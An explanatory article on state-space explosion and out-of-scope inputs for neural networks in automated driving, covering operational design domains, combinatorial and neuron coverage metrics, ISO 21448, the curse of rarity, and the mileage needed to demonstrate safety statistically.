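# State-space explosion and out-of-scope inputs in neural networks for driving

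## What state-space explosion and out-of-scope inputs are

State-space explosion occurs when the number of possible situations multiplies with each added factor, road user or time step, until nobody can examine them all. An out-of-scope input falls outside the conditions for which engineers designed a system, or outside what they specified it to handle. Both matter in automated driving because automated cars rely on deep neural networks (DNNs), many-layered functions whose parameters engineers fit to examples instead of writing by hand. These examples cover only a small fraction of the possible situations, but the car also has to act in the rest.

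Driving software usually forms a chain. Perception turns camera, radar or lidar (laser rangefinder) readings into a description of the surroundings, such as two lanes and a cyclist 30 metres ahead. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car's movement changes what its sensors pick up next, so the chain runs in a closed loop. DNNs are most common in perception, but engineers also use them for prediction and planning, and some systems replace most of the chain with a single network that maps camera images directly to a steering angle.

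To train a perception network, engineers collect images, label each one with the right answer, and adjust the parameters until the average error over the collection is small. In symbols, they minimise

(1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of examples, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its label, f the network and L a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. What they want is a low error over everything the car will meet. What they can measure is the error on a sample, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain why the two can come apart. The average approximates the wider error only if the examples are independent draws from the same population of situations, and for data as varied as street scenes such a sample is very hard to get. The standard average also gives every example the same weight. An empty lane counts as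 much as a child behind a parked van, whereas a safety engineer would weigh each case by how often it occurs and how badly it can end.

The average does not directly constrain the network where the collection has no examples, but the network will still produce an answer there. A part of the input space (the set of all inputs the function could receive) with no examples is an uncovered region. Such a region can be surprisingly similar to what the collection covers. Swedish car and truck engineers discussing a detector for animals on the road could not say how useful images from a car's camera would be for a truck, whose camera views the same road from higher up.

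### From model checking to driving

The term "state explosion" comes from model checking, a method of verifying hardware and software that computer scientists developed in the early 1980s. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with transitions between them, then writes a requirement in a formal language. The requirement might be that two processes never use the same resource at once. A program searches the states to check whether the requirement holds. If it doesn't, most such programs return an example of a run that violates it.

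In *Model Checking*, their article for the 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis explain why a system can have too many states for a computer to search. A system of n processes running in parallel, each with m states, can have mⁿ states. Ten processes with ten states each can therefore produce ten billion states, while Emerson estimates that plain enumeration may be adequate for systems with about a million. Researchers have since checked vastly larger systems by leaving out inessential detail or representing many states compactly. These techniques work for kinds of system that are common in practice, but state-space explosion is unavoidable in the worst case.

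A model checker starts from a complete description of the states, but autonomous machines come without one. In 2014 the US Air Force Research Laboratory published *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*, a year-long study by Clark, Kearns and colleagues of what makes such machines hard to certify. After workshops with industry, universities and government agencies, they named four enduring problems: state-space explosion, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour, and communication between human and machine.

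The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), whose contributors include Clark, explains that the space of decisions open to the algorithm grows exponentially with the conditions, factors and interactions, so nobody can search or test all of it. The problem is worse when other actors respond to what the machine does, as when a driver speeds up to close the gap that an automated car has signalled to enter. A decision may also depend on what happened earlier, so a tester has to consider sequences of situations as well as individual ones. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, likewise count combinations of current inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible actions.

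Ten years later, military testers had still not solved the problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists test adequacy and coverage among its challenges, and it attributes "unknown performance in untested scenarios" to black-box software and AI components.

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) applied the term to DNNs for cars in *Safely Entering the Deep*, where they define state-space explosion as "challenges related to the very large size of the input space". They count inputs, whereas Clarke and his co-authors counted the states of a system and the Air Force study counted the decisions open to a machine. Counting inputs makes sense for many perception networks because the parameters stay fixed after training, so if the network keeps no memory of earlier frames, only the image varies.

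Following the IEEE, a professional engineering body, Borg and colleagues define robustness as the degree to which a component works correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Sun glare and a dirty lens fall under this definition. A clear, well-lit photo of a newly designed road sign is neither invalid nor stressful, but a network that wasn't trained on that design may fail to recognize it. The Department of Defense used a wider definition in 2015 that also includes coping with new situations. An author who writes about "robustness" may therefore mean either sense.

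### What the 2018 review and survey found

Borg and colleagues gathered 64 papers on the verification and safety of machine learning in autonomous machines, starting from 14 and following citations in both directions. The papers cluster in two periods: 29 date from 2002 to 2007, when aerospace researchers were working on neural networks for flight control, and 25 from 2013 to 2016, when the focus was mainly on cars. The most frequently mentioned challenges were state-space explosion and robustness.

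The counts behind that ranking are small. The reviewers found six distinct challenges under state-space explosion and four under robustness, with four papers in each category. They also had to use judgement in sorting the papers. For example, they put the Air Force study under robustness and other headings, although it explicitly mentions state-space explosion. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what researchers were discussing, but it is weak evidence that one problem is larger than another.

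They also surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 20 of whom worked mainly in automotive and 14 in aerospace. Of the 49, 29 called robustness extremely important. State-space explosion scored slightly lower, with a median one step below the top of a five-step scale, but 12 people gave it no rating or answered that they did not know, against seven for robustness. Respondents with more skill in machine learning tended to rate state-space explosion higher (a rank correlation of 0.54). So robustness may have scored higher partly because of the word itself, which participants in the project's own workshops tended to translate as "something you can trust", a quality hardly anyone would call unimportant. One automotive architect, however, argued that "guard rails" around the vehicle's behaviour would keep the size of the state space from being the main challenge.

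The researchers recruited a convenience sample through their project's wider network and advertisements in LinkedIn groups, and collected answers in July and August 2017. Such a survey can show that working engineers had a concern and reveal objections the researchers had not thought of, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the industry agreed, because nobody knows whom the invitations missed. Ratings of importance also don't measure how often cars fail. None of the 49 respondents considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and their answers are now nine years old.

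### Scope and familiarity

Engineers have to distinguish two properties of an input that people often confuse. The first is whether the input falls within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The car industry's shared definition, from the engineering society SAE, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The second is whether the input resembles the training data. An input that does not is out-of-distribution (OOD), whether or not it lies inside the ODD.

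Suppose a company designs a driverless taxi for one city district, in daylight and without snow.

| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A pedestrian steps onto a marked crossing on a dry afternoon, as in thousands of training images. | An electric scooter weaves between parked cars. Scooters reached the city after the company had collected its data. |
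| **Outside the ODD** | The taxi strays over the district boundary into a street with the same markings, kerbs and traffic. | The taxi ends up on an unlit mountain road in snow. |

On the street just over the boundary, the perception network may well work as accurately as it did a minute earlier, but the taxi lacks everything else the company established only for the district, such as its map, its tests and its knowledge of local rules. A daylight scooter ride on a city street, by contrast, meets all of the ODD's conditions, so checking them would not flag it. Yet many datasets contain no scooters, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector to label the rider as a pedestrian. The prediction system would then have to predict the movement of a rider it treats as a pedestrian but who is travelling at 20 km/h.

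Neither dividing line in the table is sharp. Engineers describe an ODD in words about roads and weather, and no such description can specify details as fine as the colour of every coat. Resemblance to the training data is a matter of degree, since no two frames are identical. It also depends on sensor readings, which can change while the street stays the same, for example because the camera has aged. An input's cell does not determine whether the network gets it right. A DNN can correctly classify an object unlike anything in its training data, and it can fail on an ordinary one. Unlike these examples, adversarial inputs are constructed deliberately to make a network err, and they can fall in any of the four cells.

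Engineers measure how much of a domain they have dealt with by its coverage, which is the share of listed situations or combinations that their data or tests include. This figure depends on what is on the list, and calculating it requires counting combinations.

### How a gap leads to dangerous behaviour: ISO 21448

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. But a DNN can misread a street even when every part works. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers that case. In it, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says that its concerns about perception, robustness and unexpected decisions apply particularly to machine learning. The standard covers both driver assistance and full automation, but not cybersecurity threats.

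ISO (2022) attributes such hazards to functional insufficiencies of two kinds. In an insufficiency of specification, the engineers specified the wrong thing or left something out. In a performance insufficiency, the system cannot do what they specified well enough. Either kind can go unnoticed until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. The affected component then produces a wrong or inadequate output, called an output insufficiency, which can contribute to hazardous vehicle behaviour, alone or together with others.

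Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with a type of stop sign missing from the training data. The network generalises poorly to such signs, a weakness present once training ends. The triggering condition is such a sign at a junction. The network does not recognise it, so the car does not stop. Whether anyone is harmed then depends on what ISO counts as contributing factors rather than the source, such as the traffic in the junction and whether someone regains control in time.

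The chain of events does not always lead to harm. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the car still stops. In other cases, harm requires two weaknesses to coincide. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant that the driver must supervise. One triggering condition causes the assistant to steer a wrong path, and another prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Harm occurs only if both conditions are present and the driver is not watching.

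The difference between the two sorts of insufficiency matters to anyone who investigates a crash. A network may correctly recognise a stop sign held up by a road worker, but if the specification never required the planner to obey hand-held signs, the car will drive on, just as the first car did. More training images would fix the first car's failure but not this one, because this network already recognises the sign.

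The standard also sorts scenarios, meaning sequences of scenes, actions and events, into four areas by whether the engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For known scenarios that are not hazardous, engineers need evidence that the system behaves safely. For known hazardous ones, they can modify the system, restrict its function or arrange to hand over control. Unknown scenarios that are not hazardous do no damage. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the main difficulty, and Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a page from a vendor of simulation software, gives priority to discovering them.

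"Known" here describes the engineers' analysis, not the contents of the dataset. A team may know that wet snow on the lens blinds its camera but have no training images of it. It may also have a million images of junctions without having noticed that one arrangement of parked vans makes its detector fail.

*Driving safety forward*, from the British standards body BSI, describes verification as choosing test cases for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that engineers have already identified, and validation as covering enough of the operating environment to discover conditions they have not. State-space explosion makes it impossible to complete validation by testing every case, and the standard's goal allows for this. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, developers must show that the function is safe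 in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones is "sufficiently low". The standard also requires monitoring in the field after release, which is needed because testing before the first scooters arrived could not have exposed the taxi to one.

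## Define the scope, count the combinations and choose which to cover

An operational design domain (ODD) described as "one city district, in daylight and without snow" is too general for counting the situations a driverless taxi could meet. Engineers therefore break the ODD into factors, such as rain or the shape of the road, and list the values each factor can take. Multiplying the numbers of values gives the number of combinations, which soon exceeds what anyone can test, so engineers also have to choose which combinations to cover.

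### Writing the ODD as a list

The current international standard for such lists is ISO 34503, *Specification for operational design domain* (ISO, 2023). It sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as junctions, lane markings and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light, particles in the air and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard is mainly for systems at SAE Levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only under stated conditions. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, so ISO describes its ODD as unlimited, and no list of its operating conditions could be complete.

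ISO 34503 is written for people, but software can check an ODD only if it is machine-readable. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) translates the standard's taxonomy into Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. In the paper's template, lane markings can be clear, blurred, absent or temporary, lanes can be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and traffic travels on the right or the left. If an engineer enters a speed limit of 31 where the template allows at most 30, the program rejects the file. This catches contradictions in the description but doesn't test whether the car drives safely at 30. ASAM (2025) has since released OpenODD, a common format that lets companies exchange such descriptions as text files or spreadsheets.

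The engineers also need a rule for conditions the list leaves out. Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive definition, in which only the listed conditions belong to the ODD. Under a permissive definition, everything belongs unless the engineers exclude it. The taxi's ODD doesn't restrict road users, so the electric scooters were in scope from the day they appeared. A restrictive list of cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians would have put them out of scope, and the company would have needed a way to detect scooters and keep the taxi from driving among them.

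Suppose the taxi's engineers choose ten factors with four values each. The lane markings below come from the template by Skoglund and colleagues, and the other values are invented for illustration.

| Heading in ISO 34503 | Factor | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Lane markings | clear, blurred, none, temporary |
| Scenery | Road shape | straight, gentle bend, sharp bend, hilltop |
| Scenery | Junction | none, crossroads, T-junction, roundabout |
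| Scenery | Road surface | dry, damp, wet, standing water |
| Scenery | Road edge | kerb, barrier, grass, no clear edge |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | none, light, moderate, heavy |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight | bright cloud, dull cloud, high sun, low sun |
| Environmental conditions | Particles in the air | none, mist, smoke, dust |
| Dynamic elements | Nearest road user | car, lorry, cyclist, pedestrian |
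| Dynamic elements | Taxi's speed in km/h | 0–10, 11–20, 21–35, 36–50 |

Speed and rain vary continuously, so the engineers had to divide them into ranges. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) treats this as a requirement of any method that counts combinations. The choice of ranges affects which failures the tests can reveal. If "moderate rain" covers everything from a steady shower to a near-downpour, a detector that fails only in a near-downpour can pass if it is tested in a steady shower.

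### Counting

Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute each, simulating them all would take two years. If the engineers then realise that the state of the camera lens also matters, adding it as an eleventh factor with four values (clean, wet, dusty or scratched) raises the count to 4,194,304 and the simulation time to eight years. A team that followed only the main taxonomy of ISO 34503 could easily miss such a factor, because the standard deals with conditions inside the vehicle in an annex.

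Some of these combinations can't occur, such as those with heavy rain and a dry road. Ruling those out removes 65,536 of the original million or so. Restricting the ODD removes more. If the company excluded one value of every factor, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations would remain, less than 6% of the total, but the taxi would have to stay parked more often.

So far the list describes conditions, with only one other road user and no movement. To turn conditions into a scenario, ISO adds the automated vehicle's intended behaviour and the behaviour of everyone around it. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 behaviours for automated vehicles on highways, in cities and at hubs, and combines them with ODD settings into families of test scenarios. If the taxi could perform all 21 under every combination of conditions, its million or so combinations would become 22 million. A city taxi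 needs only some of these behaviours, but each one it needs adds another million or so combinations.

Other road users add far more combinations. Suppose the engineers describe three of them by kind, position, speed and direction, with four possible values for each factor. That adds twelve factors, for a total of 22, and gives 4²², or about 17.6 trillion, starting situations. If each of the three can carry on, slow down, speed up or turn at every time step, they have 4³ = 64 joint choices per step, so five steps allow 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, sequences from each start. The total is roughly 1.9 × 10²² sequences, which would take a computer about 600 million years to simulate at a million per second.

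Even this count leaves out how the other road users react to the taxi. Because they react to what it does, changing the planner also changes which sequences are likely, and tests of the old planner may not include the new ones.

The same growth appears when engineers divide continuous quantities into a grid. If each quantity is split into ten intervals, two quantities give 100 cells and d quantities give 10ᵈ. A million images could put one in every cell of a grid with six quantities, but with ten quantities they would reach at most one cell in 10,000. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality.

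It also makes "similar to something in the training data" a weaker claim than it sounds. On a single axis, a range that holds 1% of the space spans 1% of the axis. In ten dimensions, a cube that holds 1% of the space must span 63% of every axis, because 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. A neighbourhood large enough to contain a useful share of the data therefore includes very different rain, light and speed. The grid gives the size of the space but not the amount of data a network needs, which depends on whether the network has to see every cell or can apply what it learned in some cells to others.

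### Why counting pixels gives the wrong number

A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, each between 0 and 255, so a camera could in principle produce 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images, a number with more than seven million digits. Nearly all of them would look like television static, which no street could produce. Two views of the same empty lane also count as different images if a single pixel is one shade brighter, so the total overstates the number of situations a driver would regard as different.

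This is one reason why engineers describe an ODD in terms of roads, weather and traffic. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a detailed specification is impossible at the level of pixels because the possibilities are practically infinite. They recommend using the ODD to plan what to collect, then recording in varied real conditions so that unspecified details can vary by chance. A thousand images of one actor in the same coat on a test track might satisfy the plan, but they would lack this variation.

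Each of the taxi's 1,048,576 combinations is a description in words that fits countless possible images, and a network may respond differently to two images that a person would consider equivalent. Abrecht and colleagues call this brittleness and list sensor noise and small changes in lighting as possible causes. A correct answer on one image of a cyclist in low sun is therefore weak evidence that the network will be correct on the next such image.

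### When the space changes after training

The count is correct only while the list stays the same, but the world keeps changing after engineers train the network. When scooters arrive, "nearest road user" gains a fifth value, which adds 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations, a quarter of the original number.

Other changes, such as the ageing of the camera, alter the images without changing the list. Abrecht and colleagues note that a different camera or different image processing can have the same effect. They also mention the seasons and fashion, which changes how pedestrians look. A team that collected all its data in summer could cover every entry under "daylight" and still have no images of low sun through bare trees.

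A move to another city usually combines these changes. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that Volkswagen was testing its self-driving vans in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin. Road signs in Texas look different from those in Germany, and Oslo gets more snow than Austin. Even where two cities have the same list of conditions, some that were rare in the first, and so had little effect on training, will be common in the second.

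New conditions also affect any claims about coverage that a company may have already published. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where the vehicle will operate. If the target contains conditions outside the ODD, the company needs other measures to control the risk. A team that moves its taxi to a new city therefore has to compare its list with the conditions there before relying on the old tests.

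### Covering pairs and triples

Nobody can test every combination of factors, so testers often cover only the combinations within small groups of factors. In t-way coverage, every combination of values of any t factors must appear in at least one test. With t = 2, also called pairwise testing, the tests must include a cyclist in low sun, a cyclist on a wet road, and low sun on a wet road, but they don't have to include a cyclist in low sun on a wet road.

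This saves so many tests because each one covers many pairs at once. The taxi's ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, making 720 combinations in all. Each test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 of the 720, which means at least 720/45 = 16 tests are necessary. For triples, there are 120 × 64 = 7,680 combinations and each test covers 120, so at least 64 tests are necessary.

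| Factors considered together (t) | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,024 |
| 10 (all) | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

With ten factors of four values each, the lower limits of 16 tests for all pairs and 64 for all triples cannot be reached. If 16 tests covered all pairs, each pair would appear exactly once, and each value of a factor in exactly four tests. Any one test would then share its lane markings with three others, its road shape with three others, and so on for all ten factors. These ten groups of three could not overlap, because two tests that shared two values would repeat a pair. The groups would therefore contain 30 different tests, but only 15 others exist. Sixteen tests can cover all pairs for at most five such factors. For triples, the 64 tests would have to include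 16 with clear lane markings that cover every pair of the other nine factors, which is impossible because nine exceeds that limit of five.

Finding the smallest set, called an optimal covering array, is hard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the optimal size is generally unknown except for pairs of two-valued factors. Testers therefore use the smallest set their software finds. If that set is somewhat larger than the minimum, the extra effort is small compared with running a million tests.

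The evidence that small groups of inputs are enough comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find over 90% of software failures. This makes sense for handwritten programs, where a fault is often triggered by a condition such as "if the tank is empty and the pump is on". A DNN has no such conditions in its code. Its output depends on all its inputs through millions of fitted parameters, and the 90% figure does not establish that its failures also need only a few factors. The paper still describes covering arrays as a good fit for testing object detectors, because the problem is combinatorial.

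Pairwise tests can miss failures that need more than two values together. Suppose the taxi overlooks a cyclist only in low sun, on a wet surface, at a sharp bend with temporary lane markings. This failure needs five particular values, so it appears in an average of one in 4⁵ = 1,024 random tests. Suppose also that the software finds 30 tests that cover all 720 pairs and are otherwise random. The chance that at least one contains the failure is 1 − (1023/1024)³⁰, or about 3%. The tester could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage, but the taxi would probably still overlook that cyclist on the road. Random testing would need about 3,100 tests to have a 95% chance of finding the failure.

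The 2019 paper recommends supplementing covering arrays with random tests for this reason. A team can also raise t for the factors most likely to be dangerous in combination, such as light, surface and road-user type, and cover the rest only in pairs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one project that used three-way coverage for lane changes. The developers of SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians, used only pairwise coverage.

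The measure applies to data as well as tests. The 2022 work on combinatorial interaction testing defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid t-way combinations present in a dataset. A team can then list the combinations that occur in its tests but not in its training data, or the reverse. This comparison ignores frequency, so a pair with one image counts the same as a pair with 50,000.

Adding scooters as a fifth road-user type creates 36 new pairs, one with each value of the other nine factors, and raises the total to 756. The score of a test set that covered all 720 original pairs drops from 100% to about 95%, although every old test still works. Four new tests, each pairing the scooter with a different value of every other factor, are enough to restore the score, which is much less work than teaching the network to recognise scooters.

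### Giving some combinations more weight

A single image of a pedestrian in low sun is enough for pairwise coverage, but it is not much to train or test a detector on. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore let engineers require more images of the conditions they consider important. In their measure, k-projection coverage, k has the same role as t. Engineers give each value a weight, and the product of the weights sets the number of images required:

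coverage = Σ min(n꜀, w꜀) / Σ w꜀

The sums run over every possible combination c of values of k factors. For each combination, the dataset contains n꜀ images and needs w꜀. If low sun and pedestrian both have weight 3, the pair needs nine images. Five images score five points out of nine, and 90 images still score only nine, so extra images of common scenes can't make up for a shortage of important ones. The engineers still have to choose the weights, and the formula doesn't show whether nine images are enough.

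The measure excludes combinations that can't occur, which can raise the score without any new data. In one of the paper's examples, six data points cover three of 27 combinations, or one ninth. Excluding six impossible combinations leaves 21 and raises the coverage to one seventh. A buyer comparing two suppliers' coverage figures should therefore ask which combinations each supplier excluded.

The number of images needed for full coverage grows exponentially with the number of factors, but covering only the combinations within each group of k factors, for a fixed k, makes the growth polynomial. For 20 factors with three values each, Cheng and colleagues count 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. They give 10,260 for triples, which appears to be a mistake: 20 factors form 1,140 groups of three, each with 27 combinations, for a total of 30,780, still far fewer than the full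 count.

Cheng and colleagues also wrote a program that chooses which image to add next. At each step it solves an optimisation problem to find the combination that would raise coverage most, and a driving simulator then draws the scene. They demonstrated it with six factors: weather, lane shape, number of lanes, the lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. Weather had three values and the others two, which allows 72 combinations once the program rules out driving in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five images, the program added six, and the eleven covered all 69 possible pairs of values. The demonstration shows that software can find and fill gaps in a list, but it did not measure whether a detector makes fewer dangerous mistakes as a result.

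*ComOpT* (2021) extends the approach from single images to driving scenarios. From a list of categories such as weather, road layout and manoeuvre, it generates the scenario that adds most to k-way coverage, excluding impossible ones such as a left turn on a straight road. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, ComOpT found numerous failures in Apollo, a complete driving system. Each scenario takes place at one junction or on one stretch of road without a junction, so the tests would not cover a failure that builds up across two junctions.

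### Covering situations

An image can show that a cyclist is beside the taxi, but not that she has been catching up for three seconds. Cheng and colleagues left such changes over time for future work. Situation coverage lists things that can happen around the vehicle and measures the share that the tests have included. One entry might be "a cyclist passes on the inside while the taxi is turning". Such entries are closer to the causes of crashes than a table of weather and road surfaces is, and a safety engineer can discuss them with a driving instructor or a traffic police officer.

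The weakness of a coverage score is that nobody can say how finely to divide the list of situations. The cyclist's manoeuvre could be one entry, or 50 that vary her speed, her distance from the taxi and when she appears. If a team splits the situations it has tested into many entries and leaves the rest broad, its score rises even though it has learned nothing new. ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage. This comparison is informative only if they decide how to divide the list before they see which tests passed.

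### Covering neurons

All of these measures need a list of conditions, which neuron coverage replaces with a list of the network's parts. Software engineers have long measured which lines or branches of a program their tests run, and ISO 26262, the standard for faults, calls for such measurements. Borg and colleagues note that these methods don't apply to DNNs. A network's code runs the same multiplications for every image, so a test with a single image can run nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing.

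Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in DeepXplore, a tool that compares several similar networks to find inputs on which they disagree. A network is made of small computing units called neurons, each of which outputs a number for a given input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) set the threshold at 0.2 in DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks, after scaling each output relative to the rest of its layer. They assumed that a network behaves similarly on inputs with similar coverage, so inputs that activate new neurons should reveal new behaviour.

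DeepTest altered camera images in nine ways, including changes in brightness, rotation, blur, fog and rain. Combining the alterations doubled neuron coverage on average compared with manual test inputs. Changes in coverage correlated with changes in the steering angle. The tool found thousands of errors in three networks from a public self-driving competition.

These results are weaker evidence for neuron coverage than they appear. A change in the steering angle is not necessarily an error, since a car should steer differently on a different road. The number of errors also doesn't show that coverage helped find them, because fog and blur make images harder to read, and adding them at random would produce errors too. To show that coverage helps, a tester would have to compare the images it selects with an equal number of altered images chosen without regard to neurons.

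Cheng and colleagues also object that engineers cannot assign a meaning to a neuron in advance. A condition in hand-written code usually corresponds to something in the world, such as an open door. With a neuron, engineers can only try to work out a meaning after training, so when a test activates the neuron, it is hard to say what they have learned. *Paracosm* (2019), which describes a tool for testing driving systems, cites a 2019 paper by Li, Ma and colleagues with a similarly sceptical title, *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading*.

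Neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, although a network's output depends on how they act together. A thousand neurons can be on or off in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, but a handful of images could in principle score 100% by switching each neuron on once. DeepTest also averages the outputs of a neuron that scans the whole image, so a strong response to a small, distant pedestrian can disappear in the average, even though it may be the most important response in the scene. Neuron coverage can help testers find varied inputs when they have no better guide, but a high score is poor evidence that a network is safe.

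### Factors missing from the list

A factor that nobody has listed cannot lower the coverage figure. Suppose the taxi's engineers cover all 720 pairs, always with a clean lens, and report 100%. If they then add the state of the lens as an eleventh factor, the list grows to 880 pairs. Their tests cover the original 720 plus the 40 that pair a clean lens with each value of the other factors, so coverage falls to 760 pairs, or about 86%. The taxi was just as likely to fail with a dirty lens when the engineers reported 100%.

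More careful work can lengthen the list but never complete it. ISO states that no practical ODD definition will be exhaustive enough to cover everything in the place of deployment, and Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify every relevant property of the world. A team can still find some missing factors by comparing tests that have the same listed values but different results. Suppose a detector sees one cyclist in low sun on a wet road but misses another in the same listed conditions. Unless the network also uses earlier frames, the two images must differ in some way that the list doesn't record. If the cyclists it misses mostly wear dark coats, clothing belongs on the list. This method works only for properties that vary in the tests, so it can't reveal the effect of a dirty lens if every lens was clean.

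## Estimate how much data the rare cases need

A dataset can cover every pair of conditions on the taxi's list and still hold only one image of a cyclist in low sun. The engineers need to estimate separately how much data it takes to teach a network to recognise the cyclist and how much it takes to show that the finished taxi rarely hits cyclists.

### The curse of rarity

A network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how the parameters should change to improve the result on each example in a batch, then averages these changes. The average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move to improve performance over all possible examples. If only one example in a million shows a dangerous situation, nearly every batch contains no such example, and the average has little to do with danger.

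Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this problem the curse of rarity. They define the rarity r of a set of critical events B as

r = −log₁₀ P(B)

where P(B) is the probability that a training example belongs to B. An event with a probability of one in a million has r = 6. Liu and Feng then compare two estimates of the gradient from the same n examples. One averages the changes for all n. The other counts the change for every non-critical example as zero before averaging. Their theorem gives conditions under which both estimates are right on average, but

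variance with all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance with critical examples only

Variance measures how widely an estimate scatters from batch to batch. It halves when n doubles, so at r = 6 the ordinary estimate needs at least a million times as many examples to match the variance of the estimate that uses only critical examples. Suppose every critical example produces the same change to a parameter, and the engineers want an estimate with a typical error of 10%. They need about 100 critical examples if they use only those, which they would find among 100 million recorded examples, but about 100 trillion recorded examples if they average everything.

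The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the changes from non-critical examples cancel out, so they contribute nothing to the average gradient. The second is that the average squared change is the same for critical and non-critical examples, so non-critical examples move the parameters just as much but with no net effect. It follows that dropping the non-critical examples doesn't change the average, but keeps only a fraction P(B) of the average squared change.

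The cancelling-out assumption is plausible in Liu and Feng's own example, dense reinforcement learning, where a network learns to make surrounding cars behave dangerously to test an automated one. That network has nothing to learn from ordinary driving. The assumption is doubtful for a pedestrian detector, because an image of a pedestrian on a dry afternoon also helps the detector recognise one at night in the rain. Discarding such images would make the gradient estimate less noisy but biased.

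Liu and Feng expect the assumption about size to hold approximately at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. Later, the network handles ordinary scenes well, so those scenes produce only tiny changes to the parameters. If these changes are typically a thousandth the size of those from critical examples, the variance ratio at r = 6 falls from a million to about two. Most of the noise is then gone, but the team still has to find its 100 critical examples. Liu and Feng point out that neither assumption has to hold exactly for variance to rise steeply with rarity.

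Engineers also have to decide what belongs in B. In their 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough, since a network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Standard remedies for unbalanced data, such as giving rare classes more weight, usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, but they say the ratio for safety-critical perception is often above a million to one. The imbalance grows as the car becomes safer, because it then produces fewer critical events to learn from.

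### Miles without a death

The number of miles needed to prove that a car is safe follows from a simple calculation. Let p be the probability of a death per mile, and suppose it is the same for every mile and that miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p events per mile, a tester needs to record n miles without an event, where n is large enough that a car with rate p would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

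The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock made this figure well known in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research institute. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to a passage from the report quoted by Smith (2018) in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, on a mailing list for system-safety engineers.

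Even a fleet with half the human death rate would expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of none. If one death occurs, the tester needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two deaths about 578 million. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. The hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to the same mailing list, objects that the fleet could be larger. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the test would take 14 years.

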